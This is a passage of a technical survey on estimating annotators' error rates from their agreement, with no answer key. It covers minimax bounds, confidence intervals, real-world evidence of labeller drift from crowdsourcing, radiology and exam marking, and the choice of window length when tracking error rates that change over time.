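A loose bound could result from a poor algorithm or a poor proof. Bonald and Combes addressed this in their companion paper with a minimax result, which concerns the best any method can do on the hardest group of labellers of a given kind. They describe a group by two numbers, a and b. For each labeller, they compute √|θ_i θ_j| for the most reliable pair among the others, and a is the smallest of these values. The second number, b, is the sum of all the reliabilities. Here ε is the permitted error in a reliability, which is twice the corresponding error in an error rate.

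Apart from constants and logarithms, the hardest groups need at least

(1 − a)/(α²a⁴ε²) items to find the sizes of the reliabilities, and

(1 − a)⁴(n − 4)/(α²a²b²) items to find their signs.

Triangular Estimation, which picks the most informative pair for each labeller, needs at most about 1/(α²a⁴ε²) or n/(α²a²b²) items, whichever is larger. This number grows in nearly the same way as the minimum any algorithm needs.

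The proof of the lower bound uses pairs of groups that produce almost the same labels. For example:

| | Error rates | 1 agrees with 2 (or 3) | 2 agrees with 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 75% | 62.5% |
| Second group | 0.05, 0.222, 0.222 | 75% | 65.4% |

When three labellers are each equally accurate on both labels, and the labels are equally common, the rates at which pairs of labellers agree contain all the information about their error rates. The only way to tell whether labeller 1 is perfect or wrong 5% of the time is then to tell whether labellers 2 and 3 agree on 62.5% or 65.4% of items. After a thousand items, that gap is about two standard errors. Halving the difference in labeller 1's error rate roughly halves the gap, so detecting it takes about four times as many items. If labellers 2 and 3 had half the reliability, the gap would shrink to a quarter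 and the analyst would need about 16 times as many items, so the number needed is inversely proportional to a⁴. Only items that both labellers answered count towards their agreement rate, and these are a share α² of the total.

Bonald and Combes make the argument precise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two sources of data can be told apart. The divergence adds up over items, and until the total is large enough, any rule for choosing between the two groups will often be wrong for at least one of them.

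The argument for the sign uses four strong labellers in two opposing camps, one usually right and the other usually wrong. Swapping which camp is right leaves every correlation among the four unchanged, so the analyst can only tell the camps apart by seeing which one the remaining n − 4 labellers lean towards, and each of those is barely better than a guesser. The number of shared tasks needed to determine the sign doesn't depend on ε, because even a rough estimate needs the correct sign.

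The earlier simulation, with two labellers who were usually right and two who were usually wrong, used such a group. The labellers' reliabilities added up to 1, and the largest error in any labeller's estimated reliability averaged 0.39 for EM and 0.06 for Triangular Estimation. When the reliabilities added up to about 7, the sign was easy to find, and the average fell to 0.03 for EM and 0.045 for Triangular Estimation.

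### The same three labellers, three ways

Mazzetto and colleagues' version of the worst-case guarantee does apply to error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It assumes that everyone's accuracy is at least ½ + τ, so τ is 0.2 here. If every pair correlation is within some distance of the truth, the error rates are within 5/(2τ²) = 62.5 times that distance. To get all three error rates within 0.05 with 95% probability, the correlations must be within 0.05/62.5 = 0.0008, and so

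r = 2 ln(6/0.05) / 0.0008² ≈ 15 million items.

The delta method gives a much smaller answer. It treats the triplet formula as a straight line near the true values, and combines the slopes with the variances and covariances of the three agreement rates. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, worked out all of these quantities. For labeller 1, with r items that everyone has labelled, they are:

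| Pair | Agreement rate q | Variance × r, q(1 − q) | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.1924 | −0.833 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.2244 | −1.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.2356 | 1.667 |

Two pairs that share a labeller have related agreement rates, since a mistake by that labeller affects both. Their covariance is p(1 − p)/r for the shared labeller, times the correlation between the other two labellers. This gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.24/r = 0.0216/r for the two pairs that share labeller 1, 0.0512/r for labeller 2 and 0.1008/r for labeller 3.

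Squaring the slopes and multiplying by the variances gives 0.134 + 0.351 + 0.654 = 1.139. The covariances contribute 0.045 − 0.142 − 0.420 = −0.517. The total is 0.62 and its square root is 0.79, so the standard error of labeller 1's estimated error rate is 0.79/√r. With an answer key it would be √(0.1 × 0.9)/√r = 0.3/√r.

The same calculation for all three labellers gives these standard errors at a thousand items:

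| Labeller | Error rate | From agreement | With an answer key | Items needed without a key for each item with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0095 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 1.6 |

The best labeller is the hardest to assess, because it is compared with the two worst. About 1,400 items are still enough to get all three estimates within 0.05 with 95% probability. The guarantee requires roughly 10,000 times as many. Most of the difference comes from the factor of 62.5, because for these labellers, if all three correlations are off by the same small amount, labeller 1's estimated error rate changes by at most 1.9 times that amount.

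The companion paper's constants leave an even wider range. For the same accuracy, its upper bound is about 840 million items and its lower bound is three.

The bounds are much better at predicting scaling. For A, B and C, a² is 0.04 instead of 0.24, so by the 1/a⁴ rule they need 36 times as many items. By the delta method, A needs 39 times as many items as labeller 1 for the same standard error. An analyst can therefore use the bounds to judge how much harder one group is than another, but not to put an error bar on an estimate.

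The value of knowing the correct answers also depends on the group of labellers. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, simulated ten labellers who were right 55% to 75% of the time. When the labellers' errors were independent, an item with a known answer was worth fewer than five items without one, measured by the quality of the inferred labels. In Bonald and Combes's simulations, knowing the answers helped less as the number of labellers grew, because the answers can nearly be determined from a large group's labels.

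### Usable error bars

To get a 95% confidence interval from the delta method, the analyst computes the standard error from the observed agreement rates, as above, and takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Joglekar and colleagues extend this to larger groups by pairing up the other labellers, applying the triplet formula with each pair, and averaging the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The weights matter when some people label much more than others. In a simulation with seven labellers and a hundred items, 50% intervals were about 0.05 wide with the best weights and 0.12 with equal weights.

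Joglekar and colleagues checked their confidence intervals on simulated labellers with error rates of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Even with only a hundred items, the intervals contained the true error rate almost exactly as often as their stated confidence level implied. On three real data sets the match was reasonably close, but intervals with high stated confidence missed the true rate too often. The formula becomes unstable when two labellers agree about half the time, so they removed every labeller who disagreed with the majority on more than 40% of items, which improved the results considerably.

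Their earlier method, in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014), finds an interval for each agreement rate and then combines the most unfavourable ends. It is simpler but more conservative. With three labellers and a hundred items, its 50% intervals were 0.11 wide on average, compared with 0.07 for the newer method.

The bootstrap avoids the algebra and works with any estimator, including EM. The analyst randomly draws items from the data, with replacement, to make a new sample the same size as the original, then re-estimates every error rate. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of a labeller's estimates form an interval for that labeller's error rate. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used 2,000 bootstrap samples of 200 items each to put intervals on agreement between annotators.

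Related items should be resampled together. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) resampled whole questions because each had five answers. Resampling the answers separately would treat them as independent and could make the intervals too narrow.

Neither approach gives a reliable interval when the sample is very small. At a hundred items, labeller 1's standard error is 0.079, and the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.1 would run from −0.05 to 0.25. An error rate can't be negative, so the straight-line approximation is no longer reliable. Bootstrap samples in which a correlation is near zero or negative are also a sign that the sample is too small.

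These intervals measure sampling noise under the assumption that errors are independent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) compared an estimate based only on three automated judges with one that also used human checks of a random 10% of cases. As the judges' errors became more dependent, the average error of the judge-only estimate rose from 0.0085 to 0.034, while the average error of the estimate with human checks stayed below 0.01. Adding more items would narrow the interval around the judge-only estimate but would not bring that estimate closer to the truth.

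### Why the extra labelling mistakes stop

The finite number of extra labelling mistakes mentioned earlier is a limit on regret, the expected number of wrong labels beyond those of a weighted vote that uses the true error rates. The regret of a plain majority vote grows at a steady rate unless that vote is already the best rule. Bonald and Combes's proof for their streaming algorithm requires that error rates stay fixed and that no annotator is always right or always wrong.

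A fixed group of annotators can produce only finitely many patterns of votes, so among the weighted sums that aren't zero, one is closest to zero. Once the estimated weights are accurate enough that every sum is off by less than that distance, they give the same answer as the true weights whenever the true sum isn't zero. If the true sum is zero, both answers are equally likely, so it doesn't matter which is chosen. By the concentration bound, the probability that the estimates are still too inaccurate shrinks exponentially with the number of items, so the sum of these probabilities over an endless stream is finite.

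When a weighted vote is nearly tied, it can take many items to learn which side should win. For example, labellers with error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have weights of 2.197, 1.386 and 0.847, so labellers 2 and 3 together narrowly outvote labeller 1, by 2.234 to 2.197. By the delta method, it takes about half a million items before this margin is twice its standard error. But following labeller 1 instead would raise the share of wrong labels only from 9.8% to 10%. If an analyst re-estimated the weights with the triplet formula after every item, getting this comparison wrong would add roughly 130 mistakes in total, however long the stream ran.

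The limit on regret is as loose as the bound it comes from. For ten labellers, the limit is always at least 64,000 extra mistakes, whereas the earlier simulation of ten labellers produced fewer than two.

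## What drift is and how much real annotators drift

Drift is any change over time in a labeller's error rate, whatever the cause. Error rates may drift while labellers are still working through the shared items needed to estimate them. Labellers with error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 had to label about 1,400 shared items before all three rates could be estimated from their agreement to within 0.05. At 15 seconds an item, that is nearly six hours of work for each labeller.

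### Different causes, identical agreement

The most obvious cause of drift is a change in the labeller. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, use a distinction from psychology between mistakes, which people make because they don't yet understand a category, and slips, which they make even though they do. Practice removes mistakes, while tiredness and boredom cause slips. Some people also stop trying and click through the rest of the job. More examples help with mistakes but not with slips, and the wrong label alone doesn't show which of the two occurred.

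A labeller's error rate can change because the items change, even if the labeller doesn't. Pandey and colleagues study volunteers who sort social media posts during disasters. Posts in the category "caution and advice" may at first be urgent hurricane warnings and later be notices about contaminated water, which a volunteer trained on the warnings might miss. A change in the mix of labels can also change the overall error rate. A labeller who misses 20% of relevant posts and wrongly flags 5% of irrelevant ones has an error rate of 6.5% when a tenth of the posts are relevant, and 12.5% when half are.

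The mix of items can also change a labeller's standards. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues asked two people to mark uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate, in batches on different days. The second batch favoured recent papers, but the researchers kept some older ones in it because Levari and colleagues had reported in 2018 that a category's share of a sample can change how readily people apply that category.

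The definition of the right label may also change. If revised guidelines count sarcastic praise as negative, an annotator who keeps labelling it positive starts making errors. Finally, one person may replace another under the same account or job title.

Agreement alone cannot separate these causes. Suppose that, among the same three labellers, labeller 1's agreement with labeller 2 falls from 74% to 64.4% and with labeller 3 from 66% to 59.6%, while labellers 2 and 3 agree as often as before. Each of these stories fits exactly:

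| What happened | Labeller 1's error rate | Labeller 2's | Labeller 3's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeller 1 is tired | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A less careful person took over labeller 1's account | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| New items use a dialect that only labeller 1 reads poorly | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| New guidelines changed the right label on 20% of items, and only labeller 1 follows them | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

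The triplet formula returns the first three rows' numbers in every case, so in the last row it attributes the error to the only labeller who read the guidelines. (The calculation assumes that which items the guidelines affect is independent of everyone's errors.) If all three labellers had switched to the new definition together and kept their old accuracy, their agreement would not have changed. To tell the causes apart, an analyst needs information besides the labels, such as login records, the date of the new guidelines, or gold questions (items with known answers mixed in to check people).

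### Three shapes of drift

Mathematical treatments mostly leave out the cause of drift and restrict how an error rate can change. Bonald and Combes use a condition called bounded speed, under which no error rate changes by more than σ from one item to the next. This suits gradual tiring or learning but rules out sudden jumps, unless σ is so large that it barely limits the change.

A model with abrupt switches instead assumes that error rates stay constant except at K unknown moments, when they may jump by any amount. This fits cases where guidelines change or workers are replaced.

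The most permissive description allows any movement and adds up how much there was. Over T items, the running total is

V = Σ max_i |p_i(t) − p_i(t − 1)|, summed over t = 2, …, T,

where max_i picks the labeller whose error rate moved most at that step. A steady rise of 0.001 per item over 300 steps and a single jump of 0.3 both give V = 0.3. A lapse that raises an error rate by 0.3 and then passes gives 0.6, although the labeller ends up where they started. Bounded speed implies that V is at most σ(T − 1), and K switches imply that V is at most K, so a guarantee stated in terms of V covers both of the other shapes.

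### Two hundred photographs in one sitting

Measuring drift directly requires correct answers and a record of the order in which each person worked. The CIFAR-10H dataset has both. It contains human labels for 10,000 tiny photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a cat, a ship or an aeroplane. Each of 2,571 crowd workers labelled 200 photographs in a row, with ten attention checks scattered among them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared every worker's accuracy on the first hundred photographs and the second hundred.

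Average accuracy was 94.9%. Of the 2,571 workers, 18 (0.7%) were more than ten points less accurate in the second half than in the first. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, which required 75% correct. If most workers were near the average, chance explains few of these drops. For a worker with a constant accuracy of 94.9%, the difference between halves has a standard error of about three points, so chance would produce a drop this large in one or two of 2,571 such workers. Less accurate workers vary more, so chance could explain a few others. Harder photographs do not explain the drops, because other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs.

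Mou and colleagues describe three of the 18 in detail:

- Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs, then deteriorated sharply, and passed six of the ten attention checks.
- Worker 1004 fell to an accuracy of about 0.15 somewhere around photographs 100 to 120, recovered fully, and passed nine.
- Worker 54 improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered, and passed eight.

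Worker 1004 shows how little ten checks can detect. The checks come about once every twenty photographs, so a lapse lasting twenty photographs may include only one. The researchers chose these three workers for a model that decides when to hand an image to a person, and they wanted curves with distinct shapes. The three therefore illustrate what can happen and are not typical.

Comparing halves also misses some drift. A lapse in the middle of the session lowers accuracy in both halves, and a lapse near the beginning looks like improvement. A fall of three or four points is too small to detect in one worker's 200 labels. The analysis shows that lasting collapses are rare in a short, easy job, but it does not show how common small changes are.

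### Three students and 3,500 tweets

A sentiment data set in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, seems to show much stronger drift. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native speakers, labeled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, then labeled seven batches of 500.

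The researchers measured agreement with a version of κ (kappa), which rescales the agreement rate so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give. κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. With five labels, two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

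The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They also state that the students worked independently and could not see one another's labels in the software.

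However, the timing makes it hard to rule out me-too answers or joint discussion. Students working separately at about 15 seconds a tweet would be a minute apart after 40 tweets if their speeds differed by 10%. Yet all three labelled 901 tweets within a minute of each other and only 120 between a minute and an hour apart, which looks more like people moving through the list together. The agreement is also suspiciously high. If errors were independent, a κ of 0.98 would require each student to be wrong less than 1% of the time, compared with about 15% on tweets labelled more than a day apart. The most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, a boundary the researchers consider truly ambiguous. Discussing the tweets in one room would explain both the timing and the agreement, although the data don't prove that this happened.

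If it did, much of the decline is not evidence about accuracy. Suppose the students labelled four fifths of the first batch together, with a κ of 0.98, and the rest separately, with a κ of 0.65. The whole batch would have a κ of about 0.91. Agreement would then fall as the students began to work apart, even if each student's judgement stayed the same. The average gap between their schedules did grow, from under a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the seventh, as the end of the semester approached.

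Two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often in the later batches, which may mean that they were paying less attention. All three sped up, from a median of 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speedup came early, while agreement was still high. Without an answer key, we can't tell from the study whether accuracy fell, or by how much. An estimator that assumes independent errors would nonetheless show all three students' accuracy falling from almost perfect to mediocre.

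### Radiologists through the day

Radiology has better ground truth, because later tests or specialist review can show who was right. *Radiologists make more errors interpreting off-hours body CT studies* (2020) is one study with this kind of ground truth.

In one study, radiologists made clinically important errors in 2.0% of 2,195 daytime scans and 3.0% of 7,895 night-time scans. The error rate was 2.5% in the first half of a night assignment and 3.7% in the second. Of 32 radiologists, 22 did worse at night. Night-time patients may also be harder to diagnose, so tiredness may not explain the whole difference.

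In breast screening, accuracy can improve during a session. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 specialists who chose their own breaks. As specialists read 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. The share of cancers detected did not change, so the specialists raised fewer false alarms.

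In half of the underlying trial, two specialists read the same cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the design also ruled out a change in the cases as the explanation. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the decision threshold, meaning that the specialists became more reluctant to call a case suspicious but could still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before.

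*Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found a similar shift in Norway, across 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and the 300th case in a batch, the estimated share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 94.8% to 96.8%, but the share of cancers flagged fell from 88.6% to 82.4%. Because cancer is rare, the overall error rate still fell from about 5.5% to 3.4%, so a single error rate per labeller would show only the improvement, not the drop in cancer detection.

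The Norwegian figures count only cancers that at least one of two radiologists flagged. Colleagues may also have pointed out suspicious cases to be read first, which would make early performance look better, so Backmann et al. left out the first three cases of each batch.

Studies disagree about whether doctors' readings of medical images change with the time of day. A 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues, cited by Mou and colleagues, tested 197 radiologists in workshops and found that the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. That is by far the largest change among these studies, but a third of the workshop cases were malignant, compared with about 1% in the English screening data. Allegretto reports in *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls* that the odds of recall rose by 7% with each hour of the day for one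 type of three-dimensional mammogram. The underlying research covered 97,671 mammograms and 18 radiologists, according to The Hospitalist. In contrast, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found that neither the day of the week nor the hour had a significant effect on how well doctors read X-rays of bones.

In routine work, then, the measured changes are mostly one or two percentage points in overall error, and they go in both directions.

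### Months and years

Long-term crowd workers are remarkably steady. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for three to nine months. They compared the accuracy of everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks at the beginning and end of that person's time on the job:

| Job | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change, up or down |
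| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

On the question-writing job, a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the overall average for everyone. Practice mainly made people faster, cutting the time to check an answer from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4 seconds.

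These figures probably understate drift among all workers, since people who do badly tend to leave. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied how accurate workers had to be to get paid. A stricter requirement made people quit without making them more accurate. Of 267 workers who could see their score and needed 96%, 200 stopped once they fell below it. The long-term study would also miss any change that all workers shared, because it judged accuracy by other workers' majority vote, although that vote matched the researchers' own judgement on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000.

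Exam marking has a longer tradition of checking for drift. In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) distinguished between markers who gradually depart from the agreed criteria within a session and markers who apply them differently in different sessions.

*Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked* (2009) compared marks on a national English writing test with "true" marks set by an expert panel. Most changes in severity over the marking period were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, new markers were 0.9 of a mark too severe at first, but half a mark more lenient by the fifth check, which brought them closer to the experts. The markers knew they could lose their jobs over these checks, so their everyday marking may have varied more.

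The test-scoring company Measurement Inc. also reported small effects in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*. It found that drift between test administrations changed students' final scores by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. But final scores combine many answers, so shifts by individual markers can cancel out.

Individual markers look less stable over longer periods. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* studied a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found it difficult, though not impossible, to predict a marker's severity and consistency from one year to the next. Past data became less useful as markers joined and left the group, so over several years turnover may matter as much as changes in individual markers.

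Annotators drift at very different speeds. Workers checking answers on Mechanical Turk changed by about three percentage points over a median of about 9,000 judgements, or roughly 0.000003 per item. In Norway, the share of healthy women correctly cleared changed by about 0.00007 per case. Worker 1004's accuracy fell by roughly 0.8 within about twenty photographs, or 0.04 per item. A limit on drift speed that allows for that lapse has to be more than ten thousand times higher than the typical long-term worker requires.

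## How window length trades noise against stale data

The methods described so far give every past label the same weight, which is right only if annotators' error rates stay constant. A simple remedy is to calculate agreement from recent items only, but this requires choosing how far back to go.

### Sliding windows and forgetting factors

A sliding window keeps only the W most recent items. After each new item, the analyst drops the oldest one, recalculates the pair correlations from the remaining W items and puts them into the triplet formula as before. *Parameter Estimation in Abruptly Changing Dynamic Environments* (2019) calls this probably the most classical method for estimating something that changes.

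An exponentially weighted average lets old items fade gradually instead. After each item, the analyst computes

new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × newest value.

The forgetting factor λ, which Bonald and Combes write as β, is between 0 and 1. The newest item in the average has weight λ, the one before it λ(1 − λ), the one before that λ(1 − λ)², and so on. With λ = 0.03, the newest item gets 3% of the weight and an item 100 steps older gets 0.14%.

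Averaging W equally weighted values divides the variance of a single value by W. An exponential average with forgetting factor λ multiplies that variance by λ/(2 − λ), the sum of the squared weights. The two variances are equal when W = 2/λ − 1, or roughly 2/λ. At that length the data also have the same average age under both schemes, (1 − λ)/λ items. A forgetting factor of 0.03 corresponds to a window of about 66 items, with an average age of about 32.

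The two schemes respond differently to a sudden change in someone's error rate. Twenty items after the change, the new data make up 46% of the exponential average but only 30% of the 66-item window. After 66 items, the window contains no old data, while the exponential average still gives the old data a weight of 13%. The exponential average also needs less memory, since the window method must store the last W items to remove them later.

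### Noise and lag

Any window estimate has two sources of error. Variance is the sampling noise that comes from having few items. Bias comes from including items that annotators judged when their error rates were different.

Suppose labeller 1's error rate rises by σ per item while labellers 2 and 3 stay the same. Over the window, labeller 1's correlations with the other two average θ̄_1θ_2 and θ̄_1θ_3, where θ̄_1 is labeller 1's average reliability. Apart from noise, the triplet formula then gives θ̄_1. The items in the window are (W − 1)/2 steps old on average, so the estimated error rate is too low by σ(W − 1)/2, or about σW/2. With σ = 0.0001 and a window of 1,000 items, an analyst would estimate 0.10 when the current error rate is 0.15. The estimates for labellers 2 and 3 don't have this bias, because θ̄_1 cancels out of their formulas.

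This cancellation fails when two labellers' error rates change together. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 both have error rates of 0.1 for the first half of the window and then both start guessing, while labeller 3 stays at 0.3. The average correlation is 0.32 between labellers 1 and 2, and 0.16 for the other two pairs. The formula gives labellers 1 and 2 an error rate of 0.22, although they are now wrong half the time. It also gives labeller 3 an error rate of 0.36, although the true rate is still 0.3.

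Without drift, a longer window is always better. With steady drift, an estimate from a window of W items has variance proportional to 1/W and bias proportional to W, so beyond some length each extra item increases the total error. Mazzetto and colleagues point out that drift therefore limits how much data is useful at any moment, however long the stream has been running.

### The best window for three labellers

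Take labellers with error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with only labeller 1 drifting. The variance of labeller 1's estimate is about 0.62/W, from the delta method used earlier for the same three people. Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

0.62/W + σ²W²/4.

Its derivative with respect to W is −0.62/W² + σ²W/2, which is zero when

W = (1.24/σ²)^(1/3).

At this length, the squared bias is half the variance. The typical error, measured as root mean squared error, is about 0.93 × σ^(1/3).

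| Drift speed σ per item | Who drifts about this fast | Best window | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000003 | long-term workers on Mechanical Turk | 5,200 items | 0.013 |
| 0.00001 | | 2,300 items | 0.020 |
| 0.0001 | | 500 items | 0.043 |
| 0.001 | the steepest decliners in CIFAR-10H | 107 items | 0.093 |

The last row uses the 18 photograph labellers whose accuracy fell by more than ten points. If labeller 1 declined that fast, an estimate of an error rate of 0.1 would typically be off by about 0.1. Mou and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could follow those 18 people with a running window of only 20 photographs.

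The error depends on the cube root of the drift speed σ, so drift that is ten times slower only about halves the error. Without drift, 1,400 items gave estimates accurate to within 0.05. No window length can match that for labeller 1 unless σ is below roughly 0.00002.

An answer key helps less when error rates drift. For a fixed error rate of 0.1, checking labeller 1 against known answers reduces the standard error by a factor of 2.6. Under drift, an analyst with the key would also choose a shorter window, and the typical error falls by a factor of only 1.9.

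Collecting shared items faster can help if annotators' error rates drift as time passes, for example because they gradually forget the guidelines. Doubling the number of items per day halves the drift per item and lowers the typical error of the estimate by 21%. Without drift, doubling the data would lower it by 29%. Faster collection does not help if the error rates drift because the labelling itself tires people out.

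Choosing the wrong window can be costly. For σ = 0.00001, the errors are as follows:

| Window | Noise (standard error) | Bias | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 230 (ten times too short) | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.052 |
| 1,150 (half the best length) | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| 2,300 (best) | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| 4,600 (twice the best length) | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 23,000 (ten times too long) | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.115 |

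A window half or twice the best length increases the error only a little. A window ten times too short makes the error 2.6 times as large, and one ten times too long makes it 5.8 times as large. These ratios are the same at every drift speed in this approximation. The long window is also more misleading, because its estimates look steady. If labeller 1's error rate climbed from 0.10 to 0.33 over a window of 23,000 items, the estimate would be about 0.215. Labeller 1 would seem almost as good as labeller 2, despite now being the worst of the three.

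Forgetting also adds labelling mistakes for as long as the stream runs, even if no labeller's error rate changes, because estimates from a 500-item window always carry the noise of a 500-item sample. When labeller 1 disagrees with the other two, the two sides are nearly tied, and estimates from 500 items lead to the wrong choice nearly half the time. This adds about one mistake per thousand items, which is a small increase if the only purpose is to label the items.

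### The guarantee for a drifting crowd

Bonald and Combes proved a general bound for their streaming algorithm, which keeps one pooled agreement rate per labeller. Their version for changing error rates replaces the ordinary average with an exponential one. With n labellers, answer probability α and a drift speed of at most σ, the following holds for any positive ε up to γ/80 − 2σ/λ:

P(some estimated error rate is off by at least (4/γ^(3/2)) × (ε + 2σ/λ)) ≤ 2n exp(−2ε²α⁴/λ).

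As before, γ measures how easy the group is to estimate, but it can now change from item to item.

The proof bounds bias and noise separately. If every error rate changes by at most σ per item, an agreement rate changes by at most 2σ. The data are less than 1/λ items old on average, so the bias in the averaged agreement rates is at most 2σ/λ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the noise, because each item can move the average by at most its weight divided by α², and the squares of the weights add up to less than λ. The final step, which is the same as for fixed error rates, converts errors in the agreement rates into errors in the estimated error rates and introduces the factor 4/γ^(3/2).

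Leaving out constants and the factor 1/γ^(3/2), the error is of order

√(λ log n)/α² + σ/λ.

The first term is noise, which grows with λ, and the second is bias, which shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ^(3/2) = 2σα²/√(log n). The best forgetting factor and the resulting error are therefore of order

λ = α^(4/3) σ^(2/3) / (log n)^(1/3) and error = σ^(1/3) (log n)^(1/3) / α^(4/3).

Since the matching window is about 2/λ, its length grows like 1/σ^(2/3), just as in the example with three labellers.

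Bonald and Combes print (log n)³ in both places, which is almost certainly a misprint for (log n)^(1/3). The printed error follows from the printed λ, but that λ isn't the best choice. With ten labellers, it is about nine times too small, which makes the window about nine times too long.

The proof also has a small gap, because its bound on the bias omits the effect of starting the algorithm's averages at zero. After t items, the weights on real data add up to only 1 − (1 − λ)^t. With λ = 0.03, the total after 50 items is 0.78, so a true agreement rate of 70% would appear as 55%. The error shrinks as t grows, and dividing the averages by 1 − (1 − λ)^t removes it from the first item onward.

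Like the bound for fixed error rates, this one is very loose. Even with the most favourable λ, it guarantees anything with 95% probability about the earlier group of nine labellers only if their error rates change by at most about 0.0000000003 per item. The error rates of the long-term Mechanical Turk workers drifted about ten thousand times faster.

### Tracking ten labellers in a simulation

In practice, the algorithm works even when error rates change much faster than the theorem allows. Bonald and Combes simulated ten labellers whose error rates rose and fell smoothly between 0 and ½ in waves of about 630 items. The waves were staggered so that the average error rate stayed at 0.25. At the steepest points, an error rate changed by 0.0025 per item, too fast for the theorem to apply with any λ.

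With λ = 0.03, the estimates followed the plotted labeller's true error rate. A much smaller λ gave smooth estimates that tracked the changes poorly, while a λ close to 1 gave estimates that fluctuated widely around the right value. The estimates were less accurate when the labeller was close to guessing.

Even the good setting has a noticeable lag. An exponential average with λ = 0.03 delays a wave of this length by about 31 items and makes its swings 5% smaller. An error rate could therefore be off by up to about 0.08 at the steepest points, before any noise. (The algorithm averages agreement rates, so this is only approximate for error rates.)

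The simulation also supports the correction to the formula. For σ = 0.0025 and ten labellers, the corrected, cube-root version gives a λ of about 0.014, within a factor of about two of the value that worked. The printed version gives 0.0015, equivalent to a window of 1,300 items. That window spans two full waves, so the estimates would show only about 15% of the true swings.

A similar problem arises in quantum computers, which use repeated checks to detect errors without reading the stored data. Engineers have to infer the error rates from how often the checks fire, alone and together. Bhardwaj, Takou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation of Drifting Noise in Quantum Error Correction*, showed that a sliding window acts as a low-pass filter, which preserves slow changes and smooths out fast ones. If the error rate oscillates, a window exactly one cycle long removes the oscillation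 completely.

For a wave of known length, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a window of about 12% of that length, which by their formula shrinks the swings by only about 2%. In the simulation with ten labellers, this rule would give 75 items, close to the 66 that correspond to λ = 0.03. They also note that if the drift is a single wave, one can use a longer window to reduce noise and then correct the estimates for the known delay and shrinkage. This simple correction fails when the drift mixes several waves, because the window delays and shrinks each differently.

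### Can another method beat the cube root?

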